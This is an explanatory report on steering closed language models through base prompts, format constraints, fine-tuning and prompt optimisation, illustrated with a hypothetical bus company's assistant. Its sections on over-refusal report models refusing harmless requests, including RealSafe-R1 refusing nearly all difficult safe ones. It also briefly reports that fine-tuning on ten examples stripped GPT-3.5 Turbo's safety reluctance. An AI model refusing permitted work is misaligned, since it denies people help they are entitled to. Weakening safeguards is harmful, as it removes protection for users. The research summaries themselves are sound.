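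Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, a random half of the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Claude Opus 4.5, which powered the others. Anthropic also compared people who had asked for aggressive bargaining with those who had not. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect:

| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
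|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (p = 0.06) | +5.2 points (p = 0.43) |
| Price a seller receives | +$2.68 (p = 0.03) | +$0.95 (p = 0.28) |
| Price a buyer pays | −$2.45 (p = 0.02) | +$0.56 (p = 0.78) |

Opus also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. The median price was $12, so a gain of two or three dollars on an item is substantial. As in the Turkish study, people were poor judges of what they had received. They rated Haiku's deals as just as fair as Opus's.

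Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the evidence that the model mattered is good. The evidence that instructions didn't matter is weaker, because participants chose their own style and the estimates are imprecise. For buyers, the p-value implies that the effect of aggressive instructions could plausibly lie anywhere from roughly $3.30 saved to $4.50 lost, so these instructions could have saved buyers as much as Opus did. Anthropic also notes that other research has found effects from negotiating prompts.

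The agents followed instructions about style. One employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and Claude played the part throughout, but this style gives a buyer no reason to pay more. An asking price is a more useful instruction because the agent would otherwise have to guess it. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, and their asking prices, which averaged about $26 higher, accounted for almost all of this gap. These sellers may have owned better things, so the comparison doesn't prove that the asking price in the prompt raised the sale price.

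### Conditions under which narrowing helped

Restrictions were most useful when they stopped something that happened often and worked against the developer's goal. Let u be the share of students who would otherwise copy answers. If a ban saves each of them h points on the exam and costs every other student c points, the ban raises the average when:

u × h > (1 − u) × c

If 80% of students would copy, the ban is worthwhile as long as h is more than a quarter of c. If only 9% would, as in the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, h has to be more than about ten times c. This calculation leaves out students who do both and assumes that the model follows the ban.

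The restricted model also needs the resources to do its remaining tasks. The Turkish tutor had the teachers' solutions to check students' work against. A tutor that withheld answers but couldn't recognise a correct one would have been of little use, as would a Northmoor assistant that followed line 6 perfectly but didn't have the refund policy.

By these standards, line 3 and the company documents should improve Northmoor's answers the most. Line 6 is worth including if improper promises would be common enough or expensive enough without it. Line 2 probably doesn't improve answers about buses, and whether to include it depends on the same trade-off as the off-topic filter.

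## What does narrowing a model cost?

A passenger asks Northmoor's assistant whether dogs can travel on the bus. Line 2 limits the assistant to fares, timetables and refunds, so the model should decline, even though a bus driver would normally answer. This limit prevents unrelated uses, such as writing poems, but it also means that some passengers with reasonable questions don't get an answer.

Suppose a rule gives the right result in 90% of the cases it covers, and the model always follows it. If the model's own judgement would be right in 70% of those cases, the rule raises accuracy by 20 percentage points. If a better model's judgement would be right in 97% of them, the same rule lowers accuracy by 7 points. A useful rule can therefore become harmful when a developer switches to a better model.

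### Anthropic's shorter prompt

According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 24, 2026), the company removed over 80% of the base prompt for Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. It found "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

Under one of the old rules, Claude was to write no code comments (notes for human readers) by default, and never one longer than a short line. Under the new prompt, Claude should write code that reads like the code around it, with a similar amount of commenting. The old rule was wrong for users who wanted more documentation and for complex code that needed a longer explanation. Anthropic had accepted these failures because older models often wrote incorrect comments. It says newer models can decide well without the rule.

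In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic said the team had found instructions in the prompt that were wrong about 10% of the time. One required Claude to verify every change to a user interface, even when the user wanted only a quick wording change. The team limited it to larger changes, but Wu doubted this version too because "larger" is vague. Older models still receive the full prompt.

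Anthropic moved some of the 80% elsewhere. It put its instructions on code review and verification into skills, which are files the agent loads when it needs them, and its advice on using tools into the tools' own descriptions. The 80% figure therefore overstates how many rules Anthropic abandoned.

This is one company's report on one product, and finding no measurable loss doesn't show an improvement. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its evaluations. If it had tested each prompt on a separate set of 500 tasks, with a success rate of about 80%, the margin of error on the difference would be about five percentage points. Such a test could easily miss a loss the size of the 3% drop that a one-line prompt change has caused elsewhere. Coding evaluations also don't show whether users liked the comments. Wu said the team isn't completely confident that a given change improves the product and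 is building separate tests for habits that annoy users.

OpenAI offers some evidence that leaner base prompts help. In its advice for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, it reports that they raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding-agent runs and cut total tokens by 41–66%. The advice covers repeated instructions, examples and tool descriptions together, so these figures don't isolate the effect of removing rules.

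### Instructions that clash

When Anthropic read records of its staff using Claude Code, it found single requests that contained instructions both to leave documentation as appropriate and to add no comments. The instructions came from the base prompt, skills and users. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder first. Anthropic gives no figure for the extra reasoning.

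Instructions can also interfere without contradicting each other. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems under 27 combinations of format, persona and urgency. Some prompts asked for JSON, a text format that puts data into named fields so that other software can read it. The researchers compared each score with the sum of the separate effects:

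interaction = score − (baseline + format effect + persona effect + urgency effect)

For example, if the baseline is 80% and the three effects are −1, 0 and +1 points, the predicted score is 80%. If the actual score is 70%, the interaction is −10 points. The largest measured interaction was −12.2 points, or about 20 problems. It occurred when the prompt asked GPT-4o mini to answer in JSON as an expert developer and reminded it that the task was important.

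A developer who tested each of those instructions alone would have missed most of that loss. However, this interaction was the largest of 40, so chance probably inflated it. Each model also answered each problem only once per combination. The two GPT-4.1 models resisted the effect, and the reasoning model o3-mini did better with structured formats.

### Examples that confine the model

A model tends to copy more from an example than the developer intended. If Northmoor's only example is an apologetic reply to a refund request, the assistant may apologise to people who ask when the next bus is. Anthropic once recommended examples for tool use, but now finds that they confine its newest models to a narrow range of approaches, and prefers to build the guidance into the tool. For example, a model can infer how to use a task-list tool from the states it offers, such as "pending", "in progress"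 and "completed".

Anthropic publishes no measurement of this effect, but *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (Castillo, 2024) reports a related one. GPT-4o mini had to track objects through a series of swaps and answer in an enforced JSON format. Adding three worked examples to the prompt lowered its accuracy from 90% to 66%. When it answered in plain text, the same change lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. The test doesn't show why accuracy fell so much more in JSON. On another task, joining the last letters of names, examples helped.

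### Strict formats and reasoning

Northmoor's payment software needs a ticket number and an amount in fixed fields, so a friendly paragraph is of no use to it. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that such formats can make models reason worse. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, the models gave these shares of correct answers:

| Model | Plain text | JSON, free choice of fields | JSON, prescribed fields |
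|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89% | 90% | 89% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87% | 87% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 75% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 65% | 49% |

Some of the loss came from formatting rather than bad reasoning. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers to these problems had parsing errors, which may explain most of its collapse. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer field before the reasoning field when it used the provider's JSON mode, so it gave its answer before any reasoning. JSON worked better for classification. For instance, it helped Gemini choose among 49 diagnoses, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

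Kurt's *Say What You Mean* disputed the result on behalf of .txt, a company that works on enforced formats. One of the JSON prompts had told the model to use a tool without mentioning JSON or naming any fields, while the plain-text prompt had described its format exactly. With more closely matched prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with an enforced structure on all three reasoning tasks. Castillo reran the tests with Llama and got broadly similar results, although plain text did marginally better on GSM8K. But GPT-4o mini still did better in plain text on the swapping task, so the criticism undermines Tam and colleagues' figures more than their general point.

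Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, added a useful control, a long prose prompt that asked for the same steps as the JSON prompt. The test used hard competition mathematics:

| Model | Short prose prompt | Long prose prompt | JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 54% | 34% |

The long prompt explains part of the accuracy loss in the two weaker models, but the JSON format explains more. Haiku lost accuracy mostly because nearly half of its JSON answers reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, and a limit of 8,192 raised its accuracy to 84%. The higher limit didn't help GPT-4o mini. A simpler JSON format with one field for reasoning didn't lower Haiku's accuracy.

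Sonnet's immunity is less certain than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the test with the long JSON format, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes this to a change in the provider's service, but outsiders can't confirm that.

Researchers disagree about whether the damage comes from asking for a format or from enforcing it by blocking tokens that would break it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that the request alone lowered the scores of six open-weight models by 3.9 points on average, and that enforcement lowered them by another 1.6. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the request changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcement lowered it by 1.2 points on one model and 25.3 on another. That paper tested only three models, but its results suggest that a general figure can't replace testing the model a developer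 plans to use.

Three of the four closed models that Lee and colleagues tested scored no lower on average when asked for a structured format. But when software enforced XML, another format with labelled fields, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points because the model wrote placeholders instead of solving the problems.

Letting the model reason before it has to follow the format recovers much of the lost accuracy. Lee and colleagues had the open-weight models answer freely, then reformat the answer in a second call. This raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points over a single formatted answer, but roughly doubled token use. Starting each part of the JSON with a free-text reasoning field uses fewer tokens. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), a system that did this matched or slightly exceeded ordinary step-by-step answers. Northmoor could ask for the reason first, then the decision,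 then the amount.

### Less varied answers

The output format also influences which answer a model picks when many are acceptable. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave 44 models 31 short prompts, such as "Name a tree". When the prompt was "Pick a word", 41% of answers in ordinary chat were "serendipity". Asking for JSON raised that share to 64% and cut distinct words from 52 to 36.

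Parikh measured each answer's surprisal, which is −log₂ of its estimated share among the other models' answers. An answer that half of them give has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one that a quarter give has 2 bits. The average across all prompts fell from 1.80 bits in chat to 1.58 in JSON. Six individual models changed significantly, all toward the common answers. Enforcing the format barely reduced variety further.

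Parikh suggests that training models to use tools causes most of the effect. XML, which models also use for tools, had a similar effect. Less common data formats had no clear effect, and square brackets slightly increased variety. The request for JSON was in the user's message, but putting it in a base prompt would probably have much the same effect.

Layouts other than JSON also narrow answers. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that the full chat format, with its markers and roles, reduced variety compared with a minimal prompt, even in larger models. The loss matters for surveys, recommendations and brainstorming, but not when a passenger asks for the last bus on Sunday, because that question has only one right answer.

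### Refusing legitimate requests

*OR-Bench* (2024) counts a refusal as over-refusal if a safe answer is possible. One of its examples is a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. An earlier test, *XSTest* (2023), attributed such refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. One version of Llama 2 called questions such as how to blow up a balloon "not meaningful" and didn't answer them. Base prompts could change how often models refused, but not consistently enough to ensure safety without over-refusal.

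Later work found that several kinds of wording affect how often models refuse. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), older open-weight models refused more often when the prompt didn't insist on an answer. *Steering to Say No* (2026) found that persona prompts can make models that read images refuse requests within some of the subjects the prompts are supposed to allow. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that telling a model to put safety before helpfulness makes over-refusal worse.

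A safety instruction could make a model better at recognising unsafe requests, or it could simply make the model refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects in 13 models. If H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe ones, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

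c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily. They wrote eight kinds of prompt, each with three levels of detail. The last two columns below follow from the average d′ and c:

| Level of detail | d′ | c | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
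|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a priority | 2.36 | 0.506 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Adds conditions | 2.35 | 0.435 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Adds a default for unclear cases | 2.41 | 0.363 | 80% | 5.8% |

With more detailed prompts, the model refused more unsafe requests and more safe ones, with no significant change in d′. If 1% of 10,000 requests were unsafe, moving from the first row to the last would stop five more unsafe requests and refuse about 124 more safe ones. Northmoor's real number of wrongly refused requests would be much lower, because many of the safe requests in the test are designed to resemble unsafe ones. A small model assigned most of the test's labels, and the final labels matched a human's on only 69% of a sample.

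A prompt can give the model an alternative to refusing. Prompts that told models to clarify unclear requests raised the share of clarifying answers from 32% to 47%. Northmoor could change line 2 so that the assistant asks a question when it's unclear whether a request is about the buses. That would add a message to some conversations but turn fewer passengers away.

### The price and delay of long prompts

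Northmoor pays for its base prompt with every request. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million input tokens, a 120-token prompt costs $24 over 100,000 requests. A 5,000-token prompt would cost $1,000, although caching would reduce this.

Instructions can also create work for agents. Many software teams keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that these files significantly increased the number of steps and the cost of solving a task. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), costs rose by roughly 20% and agents followed the instructions, but they didn't complete more tasks. Extra steps also make users wait longer. According to the same book, it is easier to justify short rules that prevent a known failure, such as a rule that gives the exact command a project needs.

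Loading instructions only when they are relevant avoids some of this expense. Northmoor could add the refund policy only to requests about refunds. But if the software fails to recognise a refund question, the model will answer without the policy.

### Which limits stay worthwhile

Some of these drawbacks shrink as models improve. Recent closed models often handle JSON without losing accuracy, though perhaps not on the hardest problems. In Fan's test, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96% to 91% on competition mathematics, but the difference was only seven problems out of 133 and could be due to chance. The loss of variety is more persistent. Even GPT-5.6 Sol was among the six models with a significant drop in Parikh's test. All 13 models that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also refused more often under prompts about refusing than under prompts about answering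 directly. However, the newest models were tested on only about 30 requests per prompt.

As models improve, the benefit of rules of behaviour shrinks more than their cost does. A rule that is wrong in 10% of cases stays wrong in those cases, while the model's own judgement gets better. This fits the account Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic gives in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, in which prompts were short at first, grew as models got better at understanding them, and are now shrinking again.

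How good the model has to be before a developer can drop a rule depends on the harm that the rule prevents. Let e be the chance that the model does that harm without the rule and L the loss when it does. Let w be the share of cases in which the rule gets in the way and k the cost each time. The rule is worth keeping while:

e × L > w × k

For code comments, L is small, so a modest improvement in the model is enough to make the rule a burden. But if wrongly deleting a customer record costs £10,000 and asking for confirmation costs 10p of somebody's time on every deletion, the confirmation pays for itself unless the model makes fewer than one such mistake in 100,000 deletions. Line 6 forbids only refunds that the policy already rules out, so w is close to zero and the rule has little downside.

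Other limits supply information that good judgement can't replace. However capable the model is, it can't work out that Northmoor allows refunds for 28 days rather than 30. Legal duties often depend on such details too, and the company can't let the model waive them just because a passenger has a sympathetic case.

Anthropic advises developers to avoid constraining skills too tightly "except in highly important areas". Even with its shorter prompt, Claude Code can run in a mode where a separate model checks proposed actions against the user's instructions. If a user has said not to publish the code, the check should block any attempt to publish it. Wu said the check doesn't catch everything, so Northmoor would still want its rule for payments in ordinary code.

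## When does retraining do better than prompting?

Northmoor could pay to have a model fine-tuned on a thousand good answers, then send it a short prompt with each request instead of a long base prompt. Providers of closed models have sold supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers like these, and reinforcement fine-tuning, which uses scores for the model's own answers. By December 2026, they had stopped offering much of this.

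### What customers can still buy

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. New training will end for everyone else on 6 January 2027. Tuned models work only as long as their base model does. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the end date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. It will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will have about a week to use the result.

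As recently as 2025, OpenAI compared a GPT model to a store-bought suit and a fine-tuned model to a tailored one. It has since begun winding down its fine-tuning platform. Tessl, a software company, links this change to better frontier models that need less tuning. One developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* suspected a shortage of computing power instead.

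Claude 3 Haiku was the only model Anthropic let customers fine-tune, and it offered this through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle* page, new tuning jobs ended on 10 March 2026 and the model's end of life is 10 September. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed no other Claude model in July 2026, so customers now seem unable to tune any Claude model on Bedrock.

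Google still sells fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announce supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash for general use from 20 November 2026, but the entries for the Gemini 4 models released that month don't mention tuning.

Amazon offers the widest choice of training methods for its own Nova models: supervised tuning, reinforcement tuning, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. For reinforcement tuning, a customer supplies up to 20,000 prompts and a scoring rule, according to AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning*. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) reports cuts to several Nova models, but not to Nova 2 Lite, the first to get reinforcement tuning.

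The closed models that customers can tune are mostly small or older ones, though customers can prompt the newest. A company that wants more control can train an open-weight model on its own computers or through a service such as Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes.

### How the two methods compare

| | Base prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | None, though examples can help | Usually dozens to thousands of examples, or prompts with a scoring rule |
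| Speed of change | Minutes, plus testing | A new training run, plus testing |
| Reversal | Restore the old text | Return to the earlier model while the provider still runs it |
| Running cost | Extra tokens in every request | Fewer tokens, often at a higher price each |
| Durability | Affects only requests that include it | Affects every request |
| Model upgrade | The text carries over | The weights don't, so the customer must train again |

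The situation in the last row has caused trouble in practice. *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a post on a Google forum, describes a customer running a live service on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had scheduled to shut down in June 2026. The customer could keep the training examples, but no Gemini 3 model could be tuned yet. On Bedrock, AWS stops new tuning jobs as soon as it schedules a model for retirement, usually six months before the retirement date.

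The effects of retraining last, but training a model on one task can damage its other behaviour. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters first tried light fine-tuning, which improved its models on the target tasks but made them worse at others. Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's reluctance to answer harmful requests by tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. Even ordinary, harmless training data weakened that reluctance somewhat. If Northmoor tuned a model, it would have to retest behaviour it hadn't meant to change.

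### The price of a 4,000-token prompt

Sending a 4,000-token base prompt with each of 100,000 requests uses 400 million input tokens. OpenAI sells GPT-4.1, for example, both tuned and untuned until January. At OpenAI's 2025 list prices, the untuned version costs $2 per million input tokens, or $0.50 if they are cached, and $8 per million output tokens. The tuned version costs $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, plus $25 per million training tokens.

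Assume each request also contains 1,000 tokens of documents and questions, and each answer has 100 tokens. The tuned models need only a 200-token prompt. They train for three passes over 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each.

| | Full prompt, no caching | Full prompt, cached | Tuned GPT-4.1 | Tuned GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | $800 | $200 | $60 | $16 |
| Documents and questions | $200 | $200 | $300 | $80 |
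| Answers | $80 | $80 | $120 | $32 |
| Training | – | – | $38 | $8 |
| Total | $1,080 | $480 | $518 | $136 |

Tuning GPT-4.1 halves the bill without caching. With caching, it saves $140 on the base prompt but adds the same amount to everything else, so it never recovers the cost of training. Caching removes much of the saving in running costs that *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (AWS, 2026) presents as an advantage of tuning over prompting.

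The large saving in the last column comes from using a smaller model. An untuned GPT-4.1 mini with the full cached prompt would cost even less, at $96. Tuning therefore saves money mainly when a small model can't match a large one without it.

Labor can easily cost more than all of this. If someone spends three minutes writing and checking each of the 1,000 examples, that takes 50 hours, or $1,250 at $25 an hour. The tuned small model saves about $352 per 100,000 requests compared with the cached large one, not counting training. If the tuned model stays available for a year, Northmoor needs roughly 30,000 requests a month to recover the labor cost.

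Caching has conditions of its own. For Gemini 4 models, Google Cloud requires a shared opening of at least 4,096 tokens, so a 4,000-token prompt is 96 tokens too short unless a fixed document follows it. From 12 January 2027, storing text in the cache will by default cost 1.25 times the normal input price. If reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price and a share h of requests find the text in the cache, caching saves money when:

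1.25 × (1 − h) + 0.1 × h < 1

This holds when h is above about 22%. A busy website would probably exceed that easily, but a service with a few questions a day might not.

### Medprompt

In November 2023, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether GPT-4, a general model, could beat models that their makers had tuned for medicine. Their method, Medprompt, has three steps:

1. GPT-4 works through a set of training questions and writes out its reasoning. Software discards the reasoning that led to wrong answers.
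2. For each new question, software finds the five most similar training questions and puts them into the prompt with their reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 81.7% with a simple prompt and 90.2% with Medprompt. Google's Med-PaLM 2, tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5%. Adding random examples raised GPT-4's score by 2.2 points, written reasoning by another 3.4, similar examples by 1.1 and repeated answers by 1.8.

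GPT-4 with Medprompt beat Med-PaLM 2, which showed that a tuned specialist could lose to a general model that its makers had never tuned for medicine. But the comparison did not isolate the effect of prompting from that of tuning, because the two systems had different base models. Medprompt also drew on some 10,000 labelled questions, about as much data as many companies would use for fine-tuning. Elaborate prompts soon lost their advantage. In 2024 Nori and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, scored 96% with a minimal prompt, and that worked examples tended to lower its score.

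### How GEPA improves a prompt

Medprompt's designers worked out their method by hand. A prompt optimiser is software that rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced one called GEPA in July 2025. It needs a set of tasks and a scoring program that can also explain its scores in words. It works as follows:

1. GEPA scores the starting prompt on a validation set, a group of tasks reserved for comparing prompts.
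2. It picks a prompt from its pool. Only prompts with the best score on at least one validation task are eligible, and those that lead on more tasks are more likely to be picked.
3. The model attempts a few training tasks with that prompt. GEPA records its steps and the scorer's comments, such as "quoted the adult fare to a child".
4. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt.
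5. If the new version does better on the same few tasks, GEPA scores it on the validation set and adds it to the pool.
6. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out, and GEPA returns the prompt with the best average.

Step 2 keeps the search from settling on one prompt too early. Suppose the model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly with prompt A and only 60 with prompt B, but those 60 include ten Sunday timetable questions that it gets wrong with A. A search that kept only the prompt with the best average would discard B. GEPA can keep developing B, and an optional step can combine parts of two prompts when an application uses several.

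Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model:

| Task | Starting prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions using several articles | 42% | 43% | 62% |
| Check claims against several articles | 35% | 39% | 52% |
| Follow precise instructions | 37% | 36% | 39% |
| Use an outside model without leaking private details | 81% | 87% | 92% |

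The prompt optimizer GEPA scored 10 points higher than reinforcement learning on average and used up to 35 times fewer attempts. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning uses only a number from each attempt, while GEPA also uses an explanation of the mistake. The reinforcement learning runs adjusted only a small set of added weights and stopped after 24,000 attempts, so more training might have narrowed the gap. When a later version of the paper added two sets of mathematics problems, GEPA's average lead fell to 6 points, and reinforcement learning did better on one of the new sets.

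GEPA works on closed models because it changes only text. It raised GPT-4.1 mini's average on the same four tasks from 53% to 67%. For Northmoor, the hard part would be writing a scorer that separates good refund answers from bad ones.

### Where fine-tuning won

Fine-tuning has done best on narrow tasks with clear answers. In 2022, Haokun Liu and colleagues tuned an 11-billion-parameter model on 11 classification tasks, using just 50 labelled examples for each. It averaged 75.8%, compared with 62.7% for GPT-3, which was 16 times as large and received examples in its prompt. In 2024, Justin Zhao and colleagues at Predibase, which sold fine-tuning, tuned ten small open-weight models on 31 tasks. The tuned models beat GPT-4 by 10 points on average, although GPT-4 had only simple prompts, and a prompt optimiser like GEPA might have closed some of the gap.

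Providers report even larger gains. In Amazon's example, tuning raised Nova Micro's accuracy from 41.4% to about 97%. *Fine-Tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock for Specific Business Tasks* reports that tuning raised accuracy in sorting online comments from 81.5% to 99.6% and cut tokens per query by 85%. The 66% average gain in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025) is relative to the base models. None of these figures shows what a carefully optimised prompt could have achieved.

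Tuning can also help when a task depends on knowledge that public training data barely covers, since a prompt mostly selects skills the model already has. The software company C3 AI, for example, has its own system for describing data. Lorica reports that when models could only look up the documentation, they passed 11% of the company's coding tests. Agents and tools raised this to around 60%, but each answer took about two minutes. C3 AI now trains open-weight models on its own code.

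Retraining projects can become very expensive. Thomson Reuters spent less than $450,000 on computing for its model's final training run, but its technology chief estimates the cost of the whole two-year effort at about $40 million.

### Safety prompts and safety training

A developer may also want a model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied eight methods that need no training to four open-weight models. Some changed the prompt, while others changed the model's activations or its choice of tokens, which customers of closed models usually can't do.

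One of the prompts was Meta's standard safety prompt for Llama 2. The table shows results with and without it. The harmless requests come from XSTest, and the exam is MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68% → 90% | 9% → 23% | 56% → 52% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99% → 100% | 40% → 91% | 24% → 22% |
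| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% → 98% | 5% → 10% | 45% → 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88% → 98% | 0% → 3% | 64% → 56% |

The prompt made every model refuse more harmful requests, but the side effects were sometimes severe. Llama 3.1 8B's exam score fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. The prompt also protected against some attacks much better than others. On the same model, it cut the success rate of one attack, which adds an optimised string of characters, from 58% to 6%. It cut the success rate of another, which disguises the request in readable text, only from 71% to 53%.

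Methods that changed the model's internals were not a safe alternative. With one of them, meant to improve truthfulness, the 70-billion-parameter model refused no harmful requests and gave useless answers to ordinary ones. Si and colleagues found no combination that improved safety, truthfulness and bias together. They didn't include a fine-tuned model, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning would have had fewer side effects.

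A small experiment for a Harvard course on AI alignment did make that comparison. A student took two models with 8 billion parameters, both derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Only one, RealSafe-R1, had received extra safety training. The student wrote three base prompts: a few sentences on being helpful and harmless, eight principles, and 30 lines of rules. The student tested each model with no prompt and with every combination of the three, for a total of 16 conditions. Each run used 200 requests that a model should refuse, 200 that it should answer and 100 exam questions. The student repeated each run three times with new samples.

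With suitable prompts, the model without safety training came within 5% of RealSafe-R1's refusal rate on harmful requests. It refused about half as many difficult harmless requests as RealSafe-R1, and between a fifth and a tenth as many ordinary ones. Safety training had clearly made RealSafe-R1 refuse too often, since it refused 98–100% of the difficult harmless requests.

This result is better evidence about one overcautious model than about safety training in general. The two models also had different base models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, so training was not the only difference between them. Results varied so much between runs that the student did no significance tests. The experiment didn't include jailbreaks, and a user who argues with the model may undo the effects of a prompt more easily than those of training.

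### Choosing a method and combining them

Tuning is most useful for a stable task with many requests and clear labels, especially if it lets a small model replace a large one. Google Cloud lists classification, summarisation, chat and extracting answers from text as suitable for tuning. Prompting suits tasks that need the newest models or whose facts or rules change often. Northmoor's fares belong in the request because a tuned model could keep quoting last year's prices. An instruction the model can already follow, such as the 80-word limit, rarely justifies training.

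One application can use both methods for different jobs. Northmoor could prompt a strong closed model to talk to passengers and use a small tuned classifier, like GovTech's, to sort their messages. Thomson Reuters does something similar in CoCounsel, its legal assistant. According to Lorica, the company's own model handles 5 to 10% of the processing, mostly reviewing large sets of documents, and CoCounsel still uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

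Developers can also combine retraining and prompting on the same model. In 2024, Dilara Soylu, Christopher Potts and Omar Khattab alternated between optimising prompts and tuning weights in three small open-weight models. On average across models and tasks, this beat tuning alone by up to 60% and prompt optimisation alone by up to 6%. A prompted model can also produce training data. Northmoor could run its assistant on a base prompt for a few months, have staff correct the answers, and train a smaller model on the corrected ones. It would keep those examples when the provider retired the original model.

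## How do third parties build products on closed models?

A software firm could write Northmoor's seven-line base prompt in an afternoon, but preparing the company documents, connecting the ticket system, building the checks and testing the assistant with passengers would probably take months.

The British government has published one of the best public records of building a product on a closed model. GOV.UK Chat, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, answers questions about subjects such as tax, benefits and visas, using the guidance on the government's website. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the team built its first prototype in July 2023, and by May 2026 it was opening the service to all users of the GOV.UK app. Anthropic gave the team engineering support, which a small firm shouldn't expect.

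### From choosing a model to release

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends building the prototype with the most capable model for every task, measuring the results, and then trying smaller models to save time and money. If a smaller model fails at a task that the larger one could do, the model is the likely cause. The GOV.UK team tried several models, including open-source ones, and chose the most accurate one that was fast enough. In October 2025, *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the service kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), listed Claude Sonnet 4, which the team used without further training.

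OpenAI advises developers to start the base prompt from existing policies and support scripts. It recommends breaking these into small steps, each tied to a definite action, and covering awkward cases, such as a customer who leaves out an order number. A developer with several similar uses can write one prompt with variables. If Northmoor's software firm also served eleven other bus companies, it could leave blanks for the company name, the refund period and the staff number. Any correction or mistake in the shared text would then reach all twelve companies.

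The GOV.UK prompt tells the model to answer only from the government's guidance and to cite the pages it used. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the assistant gives a partial answer and points to the most relevant page.

Connecting the data was more complicated. GOV.UK has over 700,000 pages, and a filter removes those likely to contain personal data, leaving about 100,000. Software splits these at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages closest in meaning and ranks current, authoritative documents higher. Northmoor can skip most of this because its fare table and refund policy are short enough to send to the model in full.

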